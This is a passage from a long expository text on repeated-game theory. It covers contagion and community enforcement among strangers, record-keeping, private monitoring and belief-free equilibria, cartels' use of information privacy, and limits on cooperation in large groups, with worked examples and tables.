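| 6 | 3% | 9.9 | 98% |

The first defector earns 1.5 whenever she meets a restrainer and nothing otherwise. She meets 3.2 restrainers on average before everyone has switched to defecting, so even without discounting she makes less than 5 in total. If she had restrained, she would have earned 1 in every round for as long as the game lasted. The two options break even at a delta of about 0.68, compared with 1/3 for two people who always face each other. Nobody needs to know who defected first, because everyone ends up defecting and the first defector suffers too.

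### Why the size of the community matters so little

The number of defectors roughly doubles in each early round, so cooperation in a community a thousand times larger takes only about ten more rounds to collapse. The table gives the smallest delta at which contagion deters a defection when g is 0.5; the figures for the two largest groups are approximate. The last column is for people who recognise one another and play a separate grim trigger with each partner, so only the victim retaliates.

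| People | Restrainers a defector meets before the collapse | Smallest delta with contagion | Smallest delta with separate grim triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.998 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.945 | 0.999998 |

Separate grim triggers need (1 − delta)N to be small, because any two people meet only about once in N rounds. According to Wolitzky's survey, contagion needs only

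**(1 − delta) log N to be small,**

which is a much weaker requirement. But if N grows while delta stays fixed, contagion eventually fails too. With a delta of 0.9 it can hold a community of a thousand together, but not one of a million, where the consequences of a defection arrive too late to matter to the person who committed it.

### The victim who would rather not punish

The calculation assumes that people who meet a defection start defecting themselves, but they may not want to. Suppose that delta is 0.99 in the community of ten. The victim of the first defection has good reason to think that only one other person has switched to defecting. If the victim's next partner restrains, the victim gets 0.5 less in that round by restraining too, but the partner doesn't switch and the collapse comes later. That delay is worth about 0.60 to the victim. The victim also has a one-in-nine chance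 of meeting the first defector again and losing 0.5 by restraining. On average, the victim gains about 0.03 by restraining once more, so the threat of contagion is not credible.

Kandori addressed this by assuming a large l. If restraint against a defector is painful enough, the victim won't risk showing it. In the community of ten, an l of 0.91 is enough, however patient the players are. With a thousand people, l would have to be over 120 because the victim is so unlikely to meet the first defector in the next round. Pei calls the values needed in large groups "implausibly large".

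Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved the problem for any g and l by making the punishment milder. People can hold a public lottery after each round, with some results bringing an amnesty, after which everybody restrains again. In the example, an amnesty with a 31% chance after each round has the same effect as lowering delta from 0.99 to 0.68. Contagion then lasts about three rounds on average, just long enough to cancel the gain from starting it.

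Amnesties also give the victim a reason to punish. Holding back to slow the spread still gives up 0.5 but now gains only 0.28, because an amnesty will probably end the contagion soon anyway. More generally, one extra defector makes less difference when others are already spreading defection. Anyone who is indifferent about defecting when everyone else restrains will therefore strictly prefer to defect once they know that somebody else has switched.

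Ellison showed that sufficiently patient people can do without the lottery. They can split play into ten separate games, with rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on in the first, rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on in the second, and let a defection spread only within its own game. Because each game is played only every tenth round, its effective discount factor is about 0.90 instead of 0.99. At that value, people in the example want neither to start a contagion nor to slow one down. The method requires everyone to keep the same count of rounds from the beginning, and Wolitzky calls the realism of such strategies debatable.

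Contagion also relies on defection being the best reply whatever the other player does. If buyers meet a different seller each round, a buyer who receives shoddy goods has no reason to boycott the next seller, who is probably honest. Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz solved this problem in 2019 with a long opening phase in which bad behaviour has no immediate consequences. By the time buyers are supposed to stop buying, they can believe that bad behaviour began long ago and that many sellers have already switched to it.

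### Mistakes

Under Kandori's rule, a single mistaken defection eventually destroys cooperation for good, but under Ellison's version cooperation can recover. If each of the ten people defects by mistake once in a thousand rounds, independently of the others, some mistake happens in about 1% of rounds, and an amnesty follows about three rounds later on average. Ellison proved that payoffs approach those of full restraint as players become very patient and mistakes then become very rare.

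He proved this for a fixed number of people. With a thousand people and the same error rate, somebody makes a mistake in 63% of rounds. Amnesties must also be rarer in a larger community, since contagion takes longer to reach the person who started it. At a delta of 0.99, amnesties would occur roughly every ten rounds, and new contagions would start long before the next amnesty. Wolitzky points out that the proof does not even cover a growing population in which the total number of mistakes per round stays constant.

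### A few people who always defect

Mistakes are temporary, but a large community probably also contains some people who defect in every round, whatever happens. Ellison recognised that one such person would ruin a contagion strategy, because defection would start spreading again after every amnesty. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that in a large anonymous community no other strategy can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma either.

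Their theorem depends on people being unsure how many others always defect. Let q_n be the probability, as an ordinary player sees it, that n of the others do. The distribution is smooth if shifting it by one person makes almost no difference in a large population:

**½ × the sum over n of |q_n − q_(n−1)| → 0 as N → ∞.**

For most familiar distributions with a single peak, the left side equals the probability of the most likely number, so the condition means that no particular number is likely. It holds if each person independently has a 1% chance of always defecting, but fails if everyone knows that exactly ten people always defect.

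To see why smoothness matters, suppose an ordinary player starts to imitate the people who always defect. The community then behaves as it would if it contained one more of them. Since one more was almost as likely to begin with, the imitator can expect to do about as well as they do. In equilibrium, ordinary players must therefore do at least about as well as those who always defect. But in any round, someone who defects earns more on average than someone who shows restraint, so ordinary players can do that well only if they almost always defect too.

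The proof also limits the average payoff. With g and l at 0.5 and each person having a 1% chance of always defecting, it can be at most about 0.62 in a community of 1,000, 0.06 in one of 100,000 and 0.02 in one of a million, compared with 1 under mutual restraint. The limit does not depend on how patient the players are. Better monitoring would not raise it, because players in an anonymous game could not treat one partner differently from another even if everyone saw every action.

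This result is more damaging than the one about mistakes because it rules out every equilibrium with much cooperation, not only those that use contagion. It is less decisive when people who always defect are extremely rare. If there is an average of one such person per community, regardless of its size, the distance in the smoothness condition stays at about 0.37, and the ceiling is too high to rule out cooperation.

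### Recognising partners

Ordinary players who recognise one another can use a separate grim trigger with each partner, so someone who always defects ends cooperation only in their own relationships. But each pair must meet often enough for the threat to deter defection, and in a large population they don't. Wolitzky reports a further theorem with Sugaya that if (1 − delta)N is large, the average payoff is again close to that of mutual defection, even when players recognise one another. Players learn too little about so many people from one meeting per round, and later work on large groups generalised this limit.

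One solution is to keep groups small. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020), an earlier draft by Sugaya and Wolitzky, suggests that communities may split into separate groups and give up some of the gains from trading more widely. Another solution is to allow gossip. If partners can tell each other what they think of everybody else before they play, information about the whole population spreads as fast as contagion would, and players can punish the person who deserves it. Restraint then becomes possible again when (1 − delta) log N is small.

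Knowing who did what doesn't help if punishing the offender costs too much. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) found in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* that voluntary contributions to a public good collapse in large populations when some people never contribute, even if the others can reward particular individuals with money.

### Labels and records

Kandori's 1992 paper also showed that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each person carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. People don't need to gossip or remember faces for long. A stranger can punish a cheat on sight, and the victim's next partner need not suffer for what the cheat did.

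It is less obvious what the label must contain. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, studied an infinite population whose members come and go and know only each new partner's record. If the record lists only a person's own past actions, someone who defects against a known cheat gets the same black mark as someone who defects against an honest partner.

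If that mark lowers its owner's later payoffs by P, people restrain themselves with honest partners only if P is at least g, the gain from defecting. They punish cheats only if P is at most l, the loss from restraining alone. A record of this kind can therefore support cooperation only if l exceeds g. With both at 0.5, as in the examples above, Clark and colleagues found that the only equilibrium in which everyone strictly prefers their prescribed action is permanent defection. The same holds when two people exchange favours that lower the giver's payoff by a fixed amount, since g and l are then equal.

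When records contain errors, an l above g isn't always enough to sustain restraint. It can be enough if g is below 1, but if g is 1 or more, l must exceed g + g², which is 3.75 when g = 1.5. These results also assume that partners never play one equilibrium of their match when another would be better for both. When g is high, people one black mark away from permanent bad standing must show restraint even against known cheats, which keeps the number of outcasts from growing too large.

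Adding the partner's action to each person's record solves the problem. The community can then treat defecting against someone who restrained as an offence and mutual defection as harmless. Clark and colleagues showed that with these records, almost everyone can restrain at any g and l, provided that people stay long enough and errors are rare. eBay shows users how a seller has behaved, while Airbnb also lets them read what hosts and guests wrote about each other, which gives some of the missing context.

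A simple record can be enough to sustain cooperation if people are free to refuse a deal. Refusing an honest partner gains nothing, so the community can leave refusals unpunished and use them to punish cheats. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), by Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin, shows that seeing how a partner behaved in just two earlier interactions can be enough, even if a few people always defect.

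All these schemes need records that cheats can't escape. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) lets players erase the latest entry about themselves, as a restaurant might by bribing a customer to remove a bad review. Players can then always keep their current record, so their prospects never get worse. They restrain themselves only to improve those prospects, which have an upper limit. Each player therefore shows restraint a limited number of times, and players who stay for very long spend almost all of their time defecting.

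Starting again under a new name has a similar effect, because no punishment can leave a cheat worse off than a newcomer. Communities can respond by treating newcomers worse at first, for instance by expecting them to cooperate with established members who sometimes defect on them. Getting honest reports is a separate difficulty. Wolitzky cites evidence that in 2006 and 2007 eBay sellers often retaliated against buyers who had rated them badly, which gave dissatisfied buyers a reason not to report bad experiences. In 2008 eBay changed its system so that only sellers received ratings.

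## Private signals, 1991 to 2022: when nobody shares the evidence

Ratings and records turn scattered experiences into evidence that everyone can see, but many relationships have no such shared evidence. The two café owners who promised each other not to discount see only their own takings, just as Stigler's sellers saw only their own customers. After a poor week, an owner has to judge both whether the other café cheated and what its owner has seen. If she starts discounting as a punishment, the other owner may mistake her discounts for a new breach.

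In Kandori's and Ellison's models, each stranger saw exactly what their own partner did, so a bad experience proved that somebody had defected. When private signals are also noisy, a bad signal no longer proves that anyone defected. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori 2001) attributed the mathematical difficulty of these games to the players' lack of common information. The method of Abreu and colleagues requires everyone to agree on which promise about future payoffs is in force, and players with private signals may disagree about that. According to Kandori, economists knew little about such games until research increased sharply in the few years before his overview.

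### A bad signal that nobody acts on

Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, shows the problem in a game of two rounds. Round one is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players get 2 each if both show restraint and 0 each if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 3, and the other gets −1. In round two both players choose G or B. They get 3 each if both choose G, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. Round two represents the rest of a long relationship, which goes well or badly depending on how the players coordinate.

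Suppose both players see the same signal after round one, and it is good with probability 99% if both restrained and 1% otherwise. They agree to restrain, then to choose G after a good signal and B after a bad one. Each player expects 2 + 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.98 from restraint and 3 + 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 4.02 from defection, so the agreement holds.

Suppose each player instead sees a separate signal of the same accuracy, with independent errors. A player who kept to the agreement and sees a bad signal expects that the other player kept to it too, and concludes that the signal is an error. The other player saw a good signal with probability 99% and will therefore almost certainly choose G. Choosing G is worth 0.99 × 3 = 2.97, while choosing B is worth 0.01, so the player ignores the bad signal and chooses G. Defecting in round one then has no consequences, so both players will defect.

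The argument does not depend on these numbers. If the errors are independent, a player's own signal carries no information about what the other player saw, so it cannot change the player's best choice in round two. Wolitzky proves that both players defect in round one of every strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each player would do worse by switching to any other strategy. This holds for any nonzero amount of noise, even if a signal is wrong only once in a million rounds.

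Hitoshi Matsushima extended the result to infinitely repeated games in 1991. He assumed that signals are independent given the players' actions, that every signal can occur whatever the players do, and that the stage game has a single equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, as in the prisoner's dilemma. He also considered only strategies in which players do not randomise and behave the same way after any two experiences that leave them with the same beliefs about what the others have seen. Under these conditions, the only equilibrium is to play the stage-game equilibrium in every round, however patient the players are. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means permanent defection.

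*Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok, 2005) drops the assumption that every signal can have an innocent cause. In its model, two firms each see their own price, which depends on total output and on a random shock of limited size. If both firms restrict their output, a firm's price cannot fall below a certain level, so a lower price proves that the other firm overproduced. The firm that sees the lower price raises its own output in the next round, and its rival learns from this that the punishment has begun. If the shocks are small enough, the firms can earn the full monopoly profit whenever delta is at least 9/17, the same threshold as when they see each other's output.

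### Making the signals agree

Conclusive evidence is rare, so most later work relaxed one of Matsushima's other assumptions. Independence is the simplest to give up. In the two-round game, a player who sees a bad signal will choose B if the chance that the other player is about to choose G is below 1/4. So it is enough that when one player sees a bad signal, the other sees one too at least three times in four. This requirement stays the same as errors become rarer, because the players need their errors to coincide and more accurate signals do not ensure that.

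Mailath and Morris showed in 2002 that much of the theory of public signals still holds if the players nearly always see the same thing. Their result covers strict equilibria in which behaviour depends only on a limited number of recent rounds. If behaviour depends on rounds as far back as the start of the game, a small early disagreement about what happened can affect play indefinitely. Wolitzky calls the case of nearly shared signals important but very special. It might apply to two café owners on the same street, who lose customers to the same rain, but probably not to two on opposite sides of a city.

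Players can also make their evidence public by telling each other what they saw, but they may lie, and in the two-round game they would. Suppose they agree to choose B if either complains and G otherwise. A player who sees a bad signal believes that the other restrained. Complaining would bring both of them 1 instead of 3, so the player keeps quiet. Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, found the same obstacle in a model of two traders who exchange fruit that may spoil on the way. A trader who receives bad fruit can telephone to complain, but complaining ends the profitable trade for that trader too. Bhaskar and van Damme point out that adding any finite number of rounds does not help.

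Rewarding complaints creates the opposite problem. If each player received a payment from the other for complaining, both would complain every time. Players can therefore be trusted to report honestly only when their reports don't affect their own payoffs. With three players this is easy to arrange, because A's report about B can move payoff from B to C, which gives A no reason to lie. With two players, nobody else can receive the fine, so any fine that leaves the reporter unaffected lowers the players' combined payoff. They can reduce this loss by saving up their reports for many rounds, for the same reason that delaying information helped in the model of Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce.

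In 1998, Olivier Compte, and separately Kandori and Matsushima, proved folk theorems for infinitely repeated games in which players report their private signals to one another. According to Heller's *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (2017), players in these schemes strictly prefer to keep to the agreed actions but are indifferent between telling the truth and lying, so the schemes rely on players being honest without any incentive to be. Antitrust laws also forbid cartels from holding such conversations. Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski objected in 2006 that communication brings back public information, when the purpose of studying private signals was to learn what happens without it.

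### Cooperation that needs some defection

Without reports, players can make a bad signal meaningful by sometimes defecting. Bhaskar and van Damme call this an Orwellian feature of private signals, because cooperation then requires defection. In the two-round game, suppose each player restrains with probability m, then chooses G after a good signal and B after a bad one. With probability 1 − m, the player defects and then chooses B regardless of the signal. A player who restrained and sees a bad signal has good reason to suspect that the other player defected, and so to choose B.

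Players will randomise only if both plans give the same expected payoff. With signals that are wrong 1% of the time, this happens at m = 51.5%, and each player gets 2.54 over the two rounds. They would get more, 3 each, by abandoning restraint, defecting in round one and then choosing G. Better signals do not help, because m falls to one half as the error rate falls to zero. The punishment is too harsh. A player gains 1 by defecting but loses about 2 if the other restrained, so the two plans can be equally good only if the other player is quite likely to defect.

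Bhaskar and van Damme fixed this with a public lottery that sometimes cancels punishment, much as Ellison's amnesties do. Suppose the lottery has a 47% chance of an outcome after which both players choose G whatever they saw. The threat is now mild enough that the two plans give equal payoffs when each player restrains 97% of the time. The payoff rises to 4.85, close to the 5 that players get with perfect monitoring. They cannot restrain much more often than that, because each would then take a bad signal for an error again.

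Tadashi Sekiguchi showed in 1997 that players in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can get close to the payoff of mutual restraint if their private signals are almost perfect. In his equilibrium, each player chooses at random at the start between the grim trigger and permanent defection. V. Bhaskar and Ichiro Obara extended this result in 2002 to a folk theorem for two players. Economists call these equilibria belief-based because each player has to keep working out what the other has probably seen.

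These calculations soon become delicate. Suppose a player has seen ten good signals and then a bad one, with an error rate of 1%. She is almost sure that her partner started with the grim trigger. Either the bad signal is an error, or her partner saw a false bad signal one round earlier and has just begun to punish her. Both explanations require a single error, so they are equally likely. If she is very patient, she will show restraint at least once more, hoping that her partner still does, although the grim trigger requires defection. The punishment therefore has to be milder, and the calculation has to be redone whenever the game or the signals change. Wolitzky notes that such constructions are difficult to generalise.

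### Keeping the other player indifferent

Ely and Välimäki (1999) and Michele Piccione avoided the calculations by finding strategies in which a player's beliefs don't matter. At every point in the game, each player's strategy gives the other the same payoff from restraint as from defection. A player who is always indifferent can follow any rule, including one that keeps the other player indifferent. The result is called a belief-free equilibrium.

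In the version Wolitzky presents, each player is in a good or a bad state and sees a private signal of the other's action. The signal is wrong with probability e. A player in the good state shows restraint, and after a bad signal moves to the bad state with probability x. A player in the bad state defects, and after a good signal returns to the good state with probability y.

Let V_G be a player's average payoff when the partner is in the good state, V_B the payoff when the partner is in the bad state, and K the difference between them. Restraint and defection against a partner in the good state must both be worth V_G:

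**V_G = (1 − delta) + delta(V_G − exK)**

**V_G = (1 − delta)(1 + g) + delta(V_G − (1 − e)xK).**

Subtracting one equation from the other gives delta × xK = (1 − delta)g/(1 − 2e), which says that the expected punishment must exactly cancel the gain from defecting. Putting this back into the first equation gives V_G, and the same steps for a partner in the bad state give V_B:

**V_G = 1 − eg/(1 − 2e) and V_B = el/(1 − 2e).**

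The table shows the values for g = l = 0.5.

| Error rate (e) | Partner in good state (V_G) | Partner in bad state (V_B) | Smallest delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.83 |
| 33.3% | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |

Two patient players who start in the good state keep almost 94% of the gains from restraint even when one signal in ten is wrong. With a delta of 0.9, each switches to defection after only about 8% of bad signals. This is enough because a player who switches may stay in the bad state for a long time.

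If the false alarm rate is e and the alarm rate is 1 − e, the formula for V_G is the same as for a public good-or-bad signal, 1 − g/(L − 1). Keeping the evidence private therefore adds nothing to the loss from false alarms in this case, but it reduces how much noise the players can tolerate. A partner in the bad state has to reward good signals to keep the other player indifferent, so errors raise V_B and lower V_G. The construction fails when the two values meet, at e = 1/(2 + g + l), which is 1/3 here. The public signal would support some restraint until e reached 0.4.

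Belief-free strategies are well suited to the prisoner's dilemma but not to most other games. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004) found in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* that these strategies usually cannot produce a folk theorem in other games, even as the noise vanishes.

### Sugaya's general theorem

The first belief-free folk theorems needed almost perfect signals. In 2004 Matsushima removed this requirement for the prisoner's dilemma by having the players collect signals over a long review phase before deciding whether to reward or punish, since many weak signals together can be strong evidence. However, his method required the errors in the players' signals to be independent. If the errors were correlated, a player's own signals would give clues about how the review was going, and a player who expected to pass or fail whatever they did would have no reason to keep cooperating.

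Kandori's 2002 overview called the general case "one of the best known long-standing open questions in economic theory". Sugaya's 2011 working paper, *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, quotes that description and then answers the question for any number of players. The published article of the same title, Sugaya (2022), proves the theorem for two players. Under the theorem, patient players with private signals can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome without talking or using public lotteries. It holds for all but exceptional signal probabilities, provided that each player can see enough different signals. For two players with two actions each, the 2011 proof requires at least six signals per player, so it does not cover a plain good-or-bad signal.

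The proof divides the game into long phases. At the start of each phase, every player chooses between a generous and a harsh strategy toward one other player. Both choices are equally good for the player making them, so nobody has to guess at that moment what the others believe. Within a phase, players do have to reason about one another's signals. They first tell each other which strategies they have chosen, then play many rounds under review, and finally report what they saw. Since they cannot talk, they send these messages through their actions, which for the café owners would mean raising and lowering prices. The receiver sees each message only through a noisy signal, and much of the proof deals with the resulting misunderstandings.

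Like other folk theorems, this one applies in the limit as delta approaches 1 and does not establish how patient real players would have to be. Joyee Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky used related methods in 2020 to prove a folk theorem for anonymous random matching. Wolitzky says the proof needs an extremely high delta and the strategies are harder to interpret than contagion strategies.

### Would anyone play this way?

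Wolitzky doubts that belief-free strategies are realistic. They require a player to become more likely to defect after a bad signal, even though she believes that her partner restrained and that the signal is an error. Both actions are equally good for her whatever the signal, so she is acting on information she knows is irrelevant, which Matsushima's theorem ruled out. If her costs vary a little from day to day, it would be more natural for her to choose whichever action is slightly better that day. Her partner would then have no punishment to fear.

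Economists test this objection by adding small random shocks to each player's payoffs and checking whether an equilibrium survives. In *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008) applied this test to Ely and Välimäki's strategies in a game with perfect monitoring. They found that if strategies use memories as short as the original ones, no equilibrium of the game with shocks comes close to the original strategies. Strategies with longer memories might do better, and Wolitzky says the general question is not fully understood.

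The strategies also require x to be tuned exactly to delta. With an error rate of 10%, the right x is about 8% at a delta of 0.9 but only 0.7% at 0.99. A player slightly more patient than the strategies assume will always restrain and never punish, while one slightly less patient will always defect. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* therefore requires a strategy to be optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors at once. With independent private signals, the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma that meets this requirement is defection in every round.

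Heller raises a different difficulty, that a population playing belief-free strategies would not keep playing them. Suppose a few people start defecting all the time. They earn as much as anyone else against the original players, whose strategies keep every opponent indifferent. They get 0 against one another, while an original player who meets one of them sometimes shows restraint and loses l. Permanent defection is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so it spreads. The particular belief-based equilibria in Bhaskar and Obara's paper fail a similar test. Equilibria in which players report their signals pass a weak version of it, and cooperation can also be stable if the signals are correlated enough.

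Heller leaves open whether some other strategy could make cooperation stable when signals are independent and players don't communicate. If none can, competition authorities would have good reason to focus on preventing firms from communicating.

Real people may cooperate for simpler reasons. In *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*, Jehiel and Samuelson (2023) suppose that players learn what to expect from records of other people's games, which show what everyone did but not what signals they saw. A player sorts these records roughly, for instance into situations with and without an earlier defection. In one example, people cooperated 5/8 of the time when nobody had yet defected and 1/4 of the time after a defection. A player who applies these averages to her own partner will expect the partner to be much more likely to defect if she does, as if the partner could see her defection.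 The partner actually sees only a noisy signal, but her mistaken belief gives her a reason to cooperate.

### Cartels that prefer not to know

So far private information has been an obstacle to collusion, but some cartels have deliberately kept each firm's sales private. At their Italian meetings, members of a cartel in isostatic graphite, a material used to make electrodes and semiconductors, passed around a calculator. Each firm secretly added its own sales, so everyone saw only the total. Producers of copper plumbing tubes first compiled each firm's deliveries in a spreadsheet, but from 1998 they sent their figures to a statistical bureau that returned only totals. The firms were already breaking the law, so they were probably not hiding the details to comply with it.

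*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) explains how a cartel can benefit when its members know less about one another. Better information helps the cartel detect cheating and set the right price, but it also helps a member cheat more profitably. This last effect can outweigh the other two when firms divide up the market and each stays out of the others' territory. Each firm will notice an intruder in its own territory and can set its own price there without information about the other territories. That information is useful mainly to a firm that plans to invade them.

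For example, suppose that sales in each territory equal 4 minus the price when demand is strong and 3 minus the price when it is weak. Demand stays the same from one round to the next with probability 90%. The home firm, which has no production costs, charges 1.95 after a strong round and 1.55 after a weak one. An intruder can supply the territory at a cost of 1 per unit. If it knows how strong demand was in the last round, it can undercut whichever price the home firm is about to charge and make an average profit of 1.35. If it doesn't know, its best plan is to charge just under 1.55 every time, for an average profit of 1.07. More detailed sales figures would therefore raise the profit from intruding by about a quarter without making an intrusion any easier to detect, so the cartel's members would have to be more patient to stay together.

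Kandori's theorem that a more precise public signal never shrinks the set of equilibrium payoffs does not apply here. Players can agree to ignore part of a public signal, but nobody can force a firm to ignore what it learned privately about a rival's market. Sugaya and Wolitzky also chose assumptions under which better information does not improve detection. In another of their examples, where more precise information also makes intrusions easier to notice, an intermediate level of precision is best. They mention further work in which full transparency is best, including for firms that choose their output and face a linear demand curve. Precise evidence about who broke the agreement still helps in most of these models, but precise information about when and where a breach would be profitable can do harm.

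Privacy can matter even if costs and demand never change. Suppose that one firm alternates between high and low prices, and its rival is tempted to invade its market only when the price is high. If the rival can see past prices, it knows when the next high price is due and can invade then. If an intermediary keeps the schedule secret, the rival expects a high price only half the time and stays out. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that this secrecy can determine whether collusion succeeds. Their proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, although they note that a more complicated equilibrium would widen the range. It shows that the effect is possible, but not how common it is.

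Their evidence from real cartels is suggestive but not statistically significant. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on pooled totals also divided up territories or customers, compared with 10 of 20 others. Firms may also simply be more willing to hand over their figures if rivals won't see them.

A Japanese bidding ring provides more direct evidence. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner report in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (2026) that when the ring feared defection, it kept the chosen winner's bid secret from the members who had agreed to lose. A member who wanted to undercut the winner then had to guess how low to go and might lose the auction anyway. The guess is hardest if the winner chooses the bid at random. Using a model fitted to the ring's bids, the paper estimates that randomising could raise the firms' profits by about 56%.

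Today the intermediary may be a pricing algorithm that several competitors share. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) ask what information about demand or costs such an algorithm should disclose to the firms to maximise their joint profit. The best policy is to reveal conditions up to a certain level and lump together everything above it. Prices then stay the same across a range of market conditions, and in some conditions they are higher than a monopolist would charge.

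These results weaken a common defence in antitrust cases. Firms under investigation sometimes argue that they shared too little information to have been colluding. Wolitzky told MIT News that this argument relies on the conventional belief that colluding firms share a lot.

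## Large groups, 1980 to 2026: how much information restraint needs

The folk theorems for noisy signals fix the number of players and then assume the players are as patient as the proof requires. The members of an agreement among thousands of people may never be that patient. If they can see only the total catch or the market price, a single defection is very hard to detect, because one crew or firm among thousands hardly changes either.

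### Players too small to notice

In *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* (1982, first published as an article in 1980), Green enlarged a market by adding copies of it, which kept the ratio of firms to consumers constant. He found that firms in a large market are not visible enough to sustain the collusion Stigler described, unless their information is extraordinarily precise. A large number of firms is not enough by itself to prevent collusion. In a model without noise, *Self-enforcing collusion in large dynamic markets* (1984) found that the folk theorem can still hold as the number of firms grows without limit, provided, among other conditions, that demand grows as fast as the number of firms.

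Green's firms see only a market-wide result, but watching each player separately does not by itself solve the problem. In *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998) studied one large player who faces many small ones and sees what each of them does, with some noise. If the large player has a limited number of possible actions, the small players still behave as if none of them mattered. For example, a government might keep a file on every taxpayer, but if it can only raise or lower the general tax rate, the files will not deter anyone from evading. It needs a separate response to each taxpayer, and then its number of possible actions grows with the population.

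Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, call a player pivotal if her action can change the probability of a collective outcome by more than some threshold. They show that the number of pivotal players has a limit that does not depend on the size of the group, and that a simple majority vote reaches this limit.

Suppose that noise makes each vote as random as a coin toss, and count a voter as pivotal if their vote changes the probability of the outcome by at least 10 percentage points. In a majority vote among 63 people, the other 62 tie with probability 10.1%, so every voter is pivotal. With 65 voters, the probability of a tie among the other 64 is 9.9%, so nobody is. In a population of a million, a rule could still make 63 people pivotal by ignoring everyone else, but no rule could make more people pivotal. *Large Non-Anonymous Repeated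 Games* (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, 1998) uses such limits to show that players in large repeated games act almost as if there were no future, because a collective threat deters only people whose own conduct affects whether the group carries it out.

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, put numbers on this with a tool from computer science. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics without exposing the people in the data. A signal meets it, with parameters ε and γ, if changing one person's action multiplies the probability of any event by at most e^ε, plus at most γ. A statistic that hides a person's data this well also hides whether that person defected. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and ε is small, a defection can lower the player's average future payoff by at most ε + γ. The future has a weight of delta/(1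 − delta) relative to the present round, so the group can deter a defection only if

**gain from defecting ≤ [delta/(1 − delta)] × (ε + γ).**

For example, publishing the actions of k randomly chosen players out of n gives ε = 0 and γ = k/n. In the prisoner's dilemma with g and l at 0.5, payoffs run from −0.5 to 1.5, so the gain from defecting is a quarter of the range. With delta at 0.9, the group must therefore publish the actions of at least one player in 36 each round to sustain cooperation. In a version of Green and Porter's market where the price depends on the average output of n firms, ε + γ shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n, so collusion disappears as the number of firms grows. Pai and colleagues point out that the lack of information also removes equilibria in which everyone does worse than in a single round, because those also depend on threats.

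### The most that a threat can deter

Pai and colleagues' limit treats every round separately. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, found a tighter one by averaging over the whole course of the game:

**gain from deviating ≤ √([delta/(1 − delta)] × detectability × payoff variance).**

Detectability measures how far a deviation shifts the probabilities of the signals. It is the sum, over all possible signals, of the squared change in a signal's probability divided by its original probability, which is known as the chi-squared divergence. With a good-or-bad signal it equals (r − q)²/(q(1 − q)), where q is the false alarm rate and r the alarm rate, as before. It is 1.78 when q = 0.1 and r = 0.5, but only 0.06 when q = 0.2 and r = 0.3, the case in which collective punishment could not sustain any restraint. Dividing by the original probability gives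 a lot of weight to signals that almost never appear by accident.

Payoffs vary because players who rely on noisy signals have to carry out their threats some of the time. A player deterred by those threats must therefore do better in some rounds than in others. If everyone got exactly 1 in every round, the payoff variance would be zero, and the players could not deter a deviation that brought even the smallest gain. Perfect monitoring is an exception because detectability is then infinite.

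The effect of patience depends on the square root of the weight of the future. With a delta of 0.9999, the weight is about 10,000 and its square root about 100. Players can make a great deal depend on one round, but then less depends on the others. Suppose they review one another's conduct every 10,000 rounds and good and bad signals are equally common. Chance alone typically moves the number of bad signals by about 50, so one extra bad signal changes the result at most 0.8% of the time.

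The proof uses the same ideas. To deter a deviation, a player's expected future payoff has to vary with the signals, and vary more if the deviation is harder to detect. The future payoff is an average of the player's payoffs in later rounds, so it can vary only if those payoffs vary. Adding up these requirements over all rounds gives the formula.

Sugaya and Wolitzky apply it to a prisoner's dilemma with g and l both equal to 1, where a separate signal of each player's action is right with probability a. The players' average payoff can then be at most

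**1 − (1/5) × [(1 − delta)/delta] × a(1 − a)/(2a − 1)²,**

or 1/2 if that is higher.

| Signals right | Detectability | Highest average payoff at delta = 0.9 | At delta = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.1 | 0.997 | 0.9997 |
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.867 | 0.988 |
| 55% | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

When signals are right 55% of the time and delta is 0.9, the formula gives 0.45, which is below 1/2, so the players never both restrain in the same round. The limit would still allow an average of 0.5, the payoff from taking turns exploiting each other. Mutual restraint becomes conceivable once the signals are right a little over 55.2% of the time, or if the players are more patient.

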